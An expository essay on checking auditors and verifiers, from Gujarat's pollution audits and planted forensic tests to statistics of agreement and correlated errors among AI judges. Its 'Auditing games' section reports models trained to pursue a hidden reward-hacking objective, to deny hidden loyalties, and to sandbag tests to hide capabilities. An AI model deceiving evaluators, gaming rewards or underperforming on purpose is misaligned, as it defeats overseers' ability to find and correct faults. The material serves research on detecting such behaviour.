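In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor had to visit the plant three times a year, measure the pollution in its air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

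Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these private audits. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
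- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, and averaged the results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

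Auditors in the new system knew that someone might repeat their readings, which gave them a reason to be careful. Such back-checks can show how well auditors work when they expect to be checked, but not how well they normally work. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges therefore also made unannounced back-checks at plants in the old system. These did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator.

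The old system was badly corrupted. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% of the plants above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. In the new system, this share was 80% lower.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
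| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

These figures also give a rough estimate of the auditors' miss rate. In the old system, 44% of back-check readings were above the limit, so if auditors seldom reported violations where there were none, they missed about 65% of violations. If violations were equally common at plants in the new system, auditors there missed about 12%.

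A mismatch between two readings does not prove that the auditor lied, because a plant's emissions can change in ten days. But random changes would make the auditor's reading too high about as often as too low, and would not make readings cluster just below the legal limit. A more serious complication is that operators knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. An honest auditor would then record a reading below the plant's usual emissions, so some of the 29% may be accurate. Such preparation is unlikely to account for the improvement, because plants in both systems scheduled the audits in advance, and those facing stricter auditors had more reason to prepare.

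Better auditors do not explain the improvement either. Some audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked in the new system. In DeAngelo's terms, these firms were competent enough to discover violations, but in the old system they either did not report them candidly or did not bother to measure.

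The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to cut pollution even if their auditors were honest.

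The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The agencies that did the back-checks also took most of the final measurements, so an error in their methods could affect both results.

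A parallel experiment tested whether more inspections would work as well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) give preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for the project's funder. The regulator's inspectors increased their visits from about two to four a year and cited more plants for violations. Pollution fell by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, though the extra visits may still have had a small effect.

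### Which change made the difference

The plants in the new system got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. Such a test would also have been hard to interpret, because the changes depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could take the money and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win more business, which might be worth more to it than a good score on a back-check. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to do the measurements.

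There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Reported pollution in the old system did not jump. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the auditors had also just seen how the formula scored their first-year readings, and that feedback alone might have made them more careful. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When a plant in the old system had recently been back-checked, its auditor reported more accurately at other plants in that system, presumably because the auditor realised it could happen again.

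Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and on-site rechecks in 2012, but the court did not approve until 2015. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, had already worked out in theory why the rechecks were important. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 and had still not started on-site rechecks by 2019. Its officials looked through the audit reports themselves. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the reason was a shortage of money or staff, or pressure from existing auditors.

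J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, presents the reform as a success and describes the software that now assigns auditors. Random assignment and set fees probably help, but the 80% improvement came from a package that also included back-checks. Officials reading reports at their desks cannot replace those checks, because if the limit is 150, an invented reading of 140 looks the same on paper as a real one. Without repeat measurements, the regulator also cannot tell whether false reports have become common again.

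Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on similar schemes, but by 2019 both had kept their existing rules, which let plants certify themselves. In August 2025, the national government issued rules that provide for random assignment of environmental auditors, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains. Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports that the council, a government body, will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. If it monitors them by reading their reports, it will repeat the weakness of Gujarat's system.

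### Paying a monitor to look

The back-checks in Gujarat worked partly because pollution varies unpredictably, so an auditor could not guess the second reading. Where the answer is easier to guess, the tester can create the uncertainty herself. Rahman (2012) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look.

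Ann solves this by secretly taking some money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob does not know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money.

Rahman's main example has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner wants Friday to work, but only Robinson can find out whether he did, and looking costs Robinson effort. The owner usually asks Friday to work but now and then secretly asks him to shirk. She pays Robinson if his report matches what she asked Friday to do. If she asks Friday to work with probability μ, the payments are:

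| What the owner asked Friday to do | Robinson earns this for a correct report | And this for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Work (probability μ) | 1/μ | 0 |
| Shirk (probability 1 − μ) | 1/(1 − μ) | 0 |

With μ at 90%, a correct report of work earns 1.11 and a correct report of shirking earns 10. If Robinson always reports work without looking, he can expect 0.9 × 1.11 = 1. If he always reports shirking, he can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1. If he looks, he is always right and can expect 2, but looking takes effort worth 1, which leaves him with 1, the same as if he had guessed. Raising both payments by 10% gives him 1.2 after effort if he looks and 1.1 if he guesses, so he does better by looking and reporting truthfully what he saw.

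The contract also makes it worthwhile for Friday to obey. Robinson monitors him with probability σ, and Friday earns 1/σ if Robinson sees him working when he was supposed to. If Robinson monitors one time in ten, the payment is 10, so Friday's expected pay for working is 1, which exactly compensates him for the effort.

The owner loses some of Friday's output in each test, so she would like to test rarely, but rarer tests require larger rewards. If she asks Friday to shirk once in a thousand times, Robinson must earn 1,000 for reporting it. Rahman points out that she could avoid the lost output by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. This would show whether Robinson was looking, but not whether he could recognise bad work.

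Rahman concedes that Friday and Robinson could collude. Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do, and Robinson could then give the right answer without looking, while Friday shirked. Rahman replies that keeping the secret is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing his behaviour alone. But this is not very reassuring when two people who see each other every day can both save effort by talking.

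Strulovici objects that a different pair, the owner and the worker, could corrupt the scheme. He does not explain how, but one way would be to lie about the owner's instructions. For cases where nobody can prove what the owner told Friday to do, Rahman offers a version of the contract that relies on asking Friday. If the owner owes Robinson 10 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked, she and Friday could both claim that she had told him to work, refuse to pay Robinson and share the money. If Robinson expects this, he has little reason to check on Friday. The owner could prevent it by leaving a sealed copy of her instructions with an honest outsider before each shift.

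### Blind tests in laboratories and at airports

Police forces and businesses used such tests long before Rahman described the theory. He mentions police investigators who dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the full amount. Other investigators left money in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers already suspected of stealing. The wallet test can estimate how honest the whole force is because the officers were chosen at random. The tow-truck test can catch a thief, but it cannot show how common theft is among drivers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, mixed images of known quality with others that workers had to judge.

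Planted cases are useful in forensic laboratories because analysts seldom learn whether a match was right. Analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, but in 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began sending its analysts mock evidence disguised as police cases. The center reported that analysts had completed 901 of these samples by 2018 and had recognised only 51 (about 6%) as tests.

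A later set of results from Houston covered 376 fingerprints in 144 mock cases. The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but correct matches were missed, some of them before an examiner could make a decision. When the person who left a print was in the database, the computer search listed that person as a candidate only about 42% of the time. A test that gave examiners two prints to compare would not have revealed the search failures. Houston submitted its mock cases at the start of the process, so its results also include failures of the software and of the earlier steps in handling evidence.

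American airport screening has produced much worse results. In 2015, ABC News reported leaked results of covert tests in which Department of Homeland Security investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96%. Even allowing for chance in a sample of 70, a true miss rate below about 88% would be hard to reconcile with this result. News reports of a further round in 2017 put the failure rate at around 80%.

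The investigators knew a great deal about screening, so these rates do not mean that 80% or 96% of people who try to smuggle a weapon succeed. The rates also don't apply to ordinary passengers who have forgotten a knife in a bag, since they make no attempt to hide it. The tests do not measure false alarms, because every investigator was carrying something forbidden.

### Auditing games

AI developers can plant a fault in a model by training it in. In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of what it called an auditing game. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: producing whatever it expected reward models to score highly, even if users would not want it. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference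 for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks. The model also exploited quirks they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which was good evidence that it had learned the general objective rather than just the rewarded behaviors.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the answers.

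This was an important demonstration that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it was a very small test of how often they do. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate from about 20% to 99%. All four teams looked for the same fault, so the result depends heavily on how hard that fault was to find. The fourth team's failure fits the view that evaluators need deep access, though a single team could have failed for some other reason.

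AI auditors can repeat the same search many times, which makes it easier to estimate how often they succeed. In July 2025, Anthropic reported giving the model to AI agents that could question it and use tools to examine its internals. The agents identified the hidden objective in 13% of individual investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

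AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, widened the range of faults. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them on their own but did not help the agent find more faults. This is a reason not to judge auditors by their tools alone, since an auditor also has to decide when to use a tool and how far to trust its results.

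Britain's AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team trained five models, some honest and some that deliberately did badly on certain tests to hide what they could do. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not reliably tell them from the honest ones. A little extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who relied on it would have raised false alarms.

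### How many planted faults are enough

A verifier who finds every planted fault may still have a substantial miss rate. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Planted faults, all found | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
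| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a verifier finds every planted fault, dividing 3 by the number of faults gives a good approximation of the upper limit on its miss rate. If it misses one of 30, the limit rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

An overseer needs far fewer planted faults than re-examined passes to catch a verifier's misses. The verifier in the 1,000-claim table misses 20% of faulty claims, and the overseer had to re-examine 223 passes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. With planted faults, she would need 14, because the chance that this verifier finds all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. She also does not need to be better than the verifier at finding faults, since she knows where she put them.

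Comparing two verifiers takes more planted faults. To have an 80% chance of telling a 20% miss rate from a 40% one, a tester needs about 80 for each verifier. A laboratory that handles thousands of samples a year could do this easily. An evaluation organisation that spends three weeks on each AI model would need almost five years of doing nothing else, unless it could try many faults at once or use AI agents for the investigations.

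The formula also assumes that the faults are independent and equally hard to find. Thirty copies of the same forged invoice are little more than one test, because a verifier who recognises the forgery once will probably recognise it every time. AuditBench has an average of four models for each hidden behaviour, so its 56 models provide less information about new kinds of fault than 56 unrelated ones would.

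### Would a real fault look like this?

A tester can plant only the faults she thinks of, which can skew the measured detection rate if the verifier finds some kinds of fault more easily than others. An auditor might catch 95% of clumsy forgeries but only 20% of frauds in which a customer confirms a false sale. If nine-tenths of the planted faults are clumsy forgeries, the auditor catches about 88% of faults in the test. If real faults are split equally between the two kinds, the auditor catches about 58% of them.

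AuditBench provides evidence of this problem. Its agent found hidden behaviours more easily when researchers had taught them through invented documents than when they had shown the model examples. Anthropic used invented documents in its auditing game, so the success of its three teams may overstate how well they would find a fault that arose by accident.

Testers can reduce the problem by copying faults that caused harm in the past. An overseer of certifiers could prepare a file modelled on the one for Reynobond, with fire results for riveted panels only, and count how many certifiers asked about the cassettes. This would still leave out kinds of fault that nobody has discovered. The safest course is to publish a separate detection rate for each kind of planted fault and treat each rate as evidence about that kind only.

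Verifiers may also recognise the test. If a verifier recognises a share *r* of planted faults and always reports those, its measured detection rate is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*,

where *d* is its detection rate on the faults it takes for real. With *d* at 80% and the 6% recognition rate that Houston found, the measured rate is 81%, so the error is negligible. If the verifier recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 90%, and the true miss rate is twice what it seems. Houston's recognition figure covers only the tests that its analysts identified as such, so it may be too low if some kept their suspicions to themselves.

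Recognising a planted fault is more damaging when the tester wants to measure candour. An audit partner who hides findings to keep an important client will still report a planted fault if he knows the regulator put it there. To test him properly, the regulator would need that client to put a false sale in its own accounts without telling him. Few companies would agree, and if he missed the false sale or kept quiet about it, someone would have to remove it before investors saw the accounts. The PCAOB could test its own inspectors much more easily, by giving them a mix of sound audit files and files with known deficiencies. The inspectors would need to believe the files came from ordinary audits, but no investor would be at risk.

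The people who run these tests also need to be checked. In Gujarat, engineering colleges took the readings used to check the auditors, and nobody routinely repeated the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors. Houston's managers wrote the mock cases used to test their own laboratory and published the results. Anthropic designed the planted fault, chose the teams that looked for it and reported the results.

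A tester's claims are easier to check than a verifier's, however. An investigator who gets a mock bomb through airport security can open the suitcase and show it to a witness. A laboratory can keep records showing whose fingerprint it used. An outsider cannot so easily see whether the tester planted only easy faults or left out tests that went badly. The tester could give an outsider a sealed list of the faults before the test, which would expose any missing results, and publish the faults afterwards so that other experts could judge how hard they were to detect.

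## What agreement between verifiers can show without known answers

Back-checks and planted faults need someone who knows the right answer or can measure it better than the verifier did. Often there is no such person, for example when verifiers value an unlisted company or check a new proof that only a few specialists can follow. The remaining option is to give the same cases to several verifiers and compare their verdicts.

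### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two verifiers give the same verdict. It is usually high when both verifiers pass nearly everything. Suppose two verifiers each flag 50 of the same 1,000 claims:

| | Verifier 2 flags | Verifier 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 flags | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Verifier 1 passes | 47 | 903 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

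They agree on 906 claims, or 90.6%. But if each had picked 50 claims to flag at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960 that allows for this. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the raw agreement and *c* is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each verifier passes a claim. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 0.001/0.095, or about 0.01.

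A kappa near zero does not show that the verifiers are bad. If all 1,000 claims were sound, each verifier would have been right 95% of the time, and their flags would be unrelated false alarms. But the table would be the same if the 97 claims that at least one of them flagged were all faulty, and each verifier would then have missed nearly half of the faults.

Kappa also changes with the base rate of faulty claims. Suppose two verifiers have independent errors, an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of claims are faulty, their kappa is 0.20. If half are faulty, it is 0.49, even though their skill is unchanged and their raw agreement falls from 81% to 75%. Two verifiers who make exactly the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

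Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) compared AI auditors in this way in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* In their system, AI models rewrite the answer to a hard science question as a chain of small steps, and other models judge the steps and certify chains that pass. Additional AI models then audited 105 certified chains without seeing the answer key.

| Pair of auditors | Chains both audited | Kappa |
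|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B | 105 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b | 105 | −0.005 |
| A GPT model and a Claude model | 57 | 0.573 |

The downloadable auditors in the first two pairs accepted about 89% to 94% of the chains. Two auditors who accepted 89% and 94% at random would agree on 84% of them. The GPT and Claude models agreed on only 46 of 57 chains (81%), but they rejected many more chains than the downloadable auditors did, and they mostly rejected the same ones as each other.

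The GPT model accepted only 68% of the 105 chains, so the downloadable models may well have approved a lot of bad reasoning. But the GPT model may have been too strict, particularly as the auditors saw an abridged version of each chain, and no person or formal proof checker examined the chains. The final answers matched the key in 88% of cases, but this does not settle whether the reasoning was sound, because a correct answer can rest on a bad argument. The GPT model rejected the argument for 25 correct answers.

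### Three verifiers and no answer key

With a third verifier, agreement rates can reveal how accurate each verifier is, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose that verifier 1 is right with probability *p*₁, whether a claim is sound or faulty, and that verifiers 2 and 3 are right with probabilities *p*₂ and *p*₃. Suppose also that they make their errors independently. Verifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

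*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives an equation that factorises:

(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1) = 2*a*₁₂ − 1.

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include verifier 1, and dividing by the equation for the pair that does not, removes *p*₂ and *p*₃:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

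If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so *p*₁ is 0.9. The other equations then give 0.8 for *p*₂ and 0.7 for *p*₃.

The square root could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Verifiers with these accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often as verifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Ruling out the lower set requires assuming that the verifiers do better than guessing.

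*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates an AI judge's error rates from repeated verdicts. It uses a milder assumption, that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The smallest model tested accepted about 79% of wrong answers but still met this condition, because it accepted about 88% of right ones. A majority vote over many runs of such a judge would approve most wrong answers.

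The assumption of independence causes more trouble. In the example, verifier 1 is wrong on 100 claims in 1,000 and verifier 2 on 200, so independent errors would coincide on 20. Suppose they coincide on 75 instead, because both verifiers trust the same kind of forged letter. The two now agree on 85% of claims. Their accuracies have not changed, and neither has their agreement with verifier 3, but the formula gives very different results:

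| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Verifier 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Verifier 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The estimated accuracies are too high for the two verifiers who share errors and too low for the one who works independently. We can detect this from the agreement rates only when they imply an impossible accuracy, because otherwise three rates can always be matched to three unknown accuracies. In this example, that happens only when verifiers 1 and 2 agree on more than 87.5% of claims, which puts verifier 1's estimated accuracy above 100%.

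A fourth verifier would help somewhat, because four accuracies would have to account for the agreement rates of six pairs. If only two of the verifiers shared errors, the fit would usually be poor. But if all four had learned from the same faulty textbook, the rates could fit perfectly, and the formula would measure how closely each verifier followed the textbook.

Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. With 100 claims, chance could easily lower the measured agreement between verifiers 2 and 3 from 62% to 57%, which would raise verifier 1's estimated accuracy to 102%.

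### When sound and faulty claims differ

Few verifiers are equally accurate on sound and faulty claims, so more general methods estimate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Statisticians call these methods latent-class methods because nobody observes each claim's true class, sound or faulty.

Three verifiers who each pass or flag a claim can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the base rate. If the verifiers' errors are independent given the true state of a claim, the data are just enough to determine the unknowns, apart from the mirror-image solution that swaps good and bad claims.

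Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method of this kind for errors in patient records. It starts with a guess at the true verdicts, such as the majority's. It then estimates each observer's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Each revision gives more weight to observers who seem more accurate. The method can handle more than two possible verdicts.

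Hui and Walter published another solution in 1980 that needs only two tests but applies them to two populations. Each population gives three independent numbers, which makes six in total, enough to solve for six unknowns: each test's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and each population's base rate. The base rates must differ, and each test must have the same error rates in both populations. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers and proposes splitting the data statistically when there is only one population. That is risky if the split separates easy cases from hard ones, because the error rates would then differ between the two groups.

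Both methods need errors to be independent given the truth. Researchers can instead try to model the dependence, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does for AI judges. It argues that shared training data, designs and prompts create a network of dependencies among the judges, which models that sort judges into separate groups would miss.

But a model of the dependence is also an assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without any restriction on how verifiers' errors depend on one another, we can learn nothing about the base rate from their verdicts. If the verifiers produced the same mix of verdicts on faulty claims as on sound ones, any base rate from 0% to 100% would fit the data. Real verifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but we cannot rule it out from their verdicts alone.

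Known answers narrow the range of possible base rates, even if they come from elsewhere. If 5% of claims are faulty, a verifier with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 13.5% of all claims. Suppose a user doesn't know the base rate, but earlier tests have shown that the detection rate is at least 80% and the false-alarm rate at most 10%. The method of Chen and colleagues would then put the base rate between 3.9% and 16.9%. Recording which verifier gave which verdict can also narrow the range. When three AI models labelled toxic text, calibrating each model separately made the range roughly half as wide as counting votes did.

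### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement supports some conclusions without any statistical assumptions. If two verifiers disagree on 30 of 100 claims, at least one of them is wrong each time, so they made at least 30 errors between them. They cannot both be more than 85% accurate, whether or not their errors are independent.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. A user sets a minimum ability for a group of AI judges, and a program lists every combination of scores consistent with their verdicts. The alarm goes off if no combination has every judge meeting the minimum. At least one judge then falls short, so there are no false alarms, but the alarm does not show which judge is at fault.

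A related paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), applied the method to judges who had compared 25 pairs of AI answers, calling each pair a win for one side or a tie. The judges' disagreements proved that they could not all be more than about 46% accurate on every one of the three verdicts. But according to the paper, the logic can never detect that judges who agree are wrong, so if ten judges all pass a faulty claim, the method will not flag it.

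The method also depends on its software being correct. The documentation for NTQR, the project behind the method, describes the checking of its code as "patchy" and the question of who judges the judges as "inescapable".

Another approach is to question a verifier instead of comparing it with others. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which borrows from cryptographic methods for proving knowledge of a secret. An AI judge that claims to know the right label for an item must produce a similar item and commit to a label for it. A checker then picks one of two challenges at random. In one, the new item must match the original on each criterion of a written rubric, including the parts of compound criteria. In the other, the rubric as a whole must give the same result for both items.

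The idea is that a bluffing judge can prepare for one challenge but not for both. De Wynter calculates that it has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round, and so at most about a 1.6% chance of passing three. Those figures seem too low, because a judge that could always pass the challenge it had prepared for would have a 1/2 chance of passing each round and a 1/8 chance of passing three, though more rounds would still expose it.

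In one experiment, a simple classifier passed the challenges on all items of the kind it had learned to label and on 5% of unfamiliar ones. In another, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. It passed on about 87% of items when given the intended rubric and on about 1% when given a different one.

These differences are large, but the method still needs outside knowledge. The rubric has to define a correct label, and de Wynter acknowledges that confidence in the result may be misplaced if the definition is poor. In the West Frisian experiment, GPT-4.1 was also the checker, so the judge and the checker could misread a criterion in the same way. De Wynter had also first tuned the prompts on items that native speakers had labelled. The challenges therefore test whether a judge applies a standard consistently, but someone else has to establish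 that the standard is right.

### AI models often make the same mistakes

Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the models tend to be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

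A panel's effective number of votes is a way to express the cost of shared errors. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, this number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If they always err together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, all use this formula:

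| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adding judges soon stops helping because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, a thousand similar judges would provide fewer than three effective votes.

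Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent one. However, the known answer was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

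The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two AI answers, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 leading and small models had 3.8 effective votes, a measure of how much separate evidence a panel provides, but was slightly less accurate, at 91.5%. A panel that provides more separate evidence can therefore still be wrong more often.

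Shared errors also occur in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority answer was right for only 84.3%. The best single model got 90.5% right, though identifying it required the answer key.

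*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong. But the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters.

A panel can do better than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. Errors there correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

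Measuring a system's quality by its own verifier's approval can hide serious errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied "cascades", in which a cheap AI model answers each question, a second model accepts or rejects the answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. They used mathematics problems and hid the correct answers from the verifier. When they retrained the cheap model on the corrections, it got worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate estimated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3%.

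Rajput and colleagues measured these error rates on real models, though in a single training run. They also found that the same verifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 55% as the answering model grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler mistakes, but did not measure whether the verifier's errors were correlated with the answering model's.

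Their tests of remedies, by contrast, were simulated. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the error rate from 25% to 14%, while a perfect check of a random 40% of answers cut it only to 22%. That independence was built into the simulation, and real AI models may not have it. A random check with known answers also reveals the true error rate.

### How measurement institutes compare their standards

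A laboratory that tests kettles calibrates its meter against a more accurate instrument, which was itself calibrated against an even more accurate one. This chain ends at a national measurement institute, such as NIST in the United States, NPL in Britain or PTB in Germany. No higher laboratory exists to check their measurements, so the institutes compare their results with one another. Since 1999 they have done so under a mutual recognition arrangement, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures coordinates the comparisons.

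In a typical comparison, one institute sends a stable object, such as a voltage source or a metal weight, to each of the others in turn. The first institute measures the object again between visits to check for drift. Each institute reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organisers combine the results into a reference value and publish how far each named institute's result was from it.

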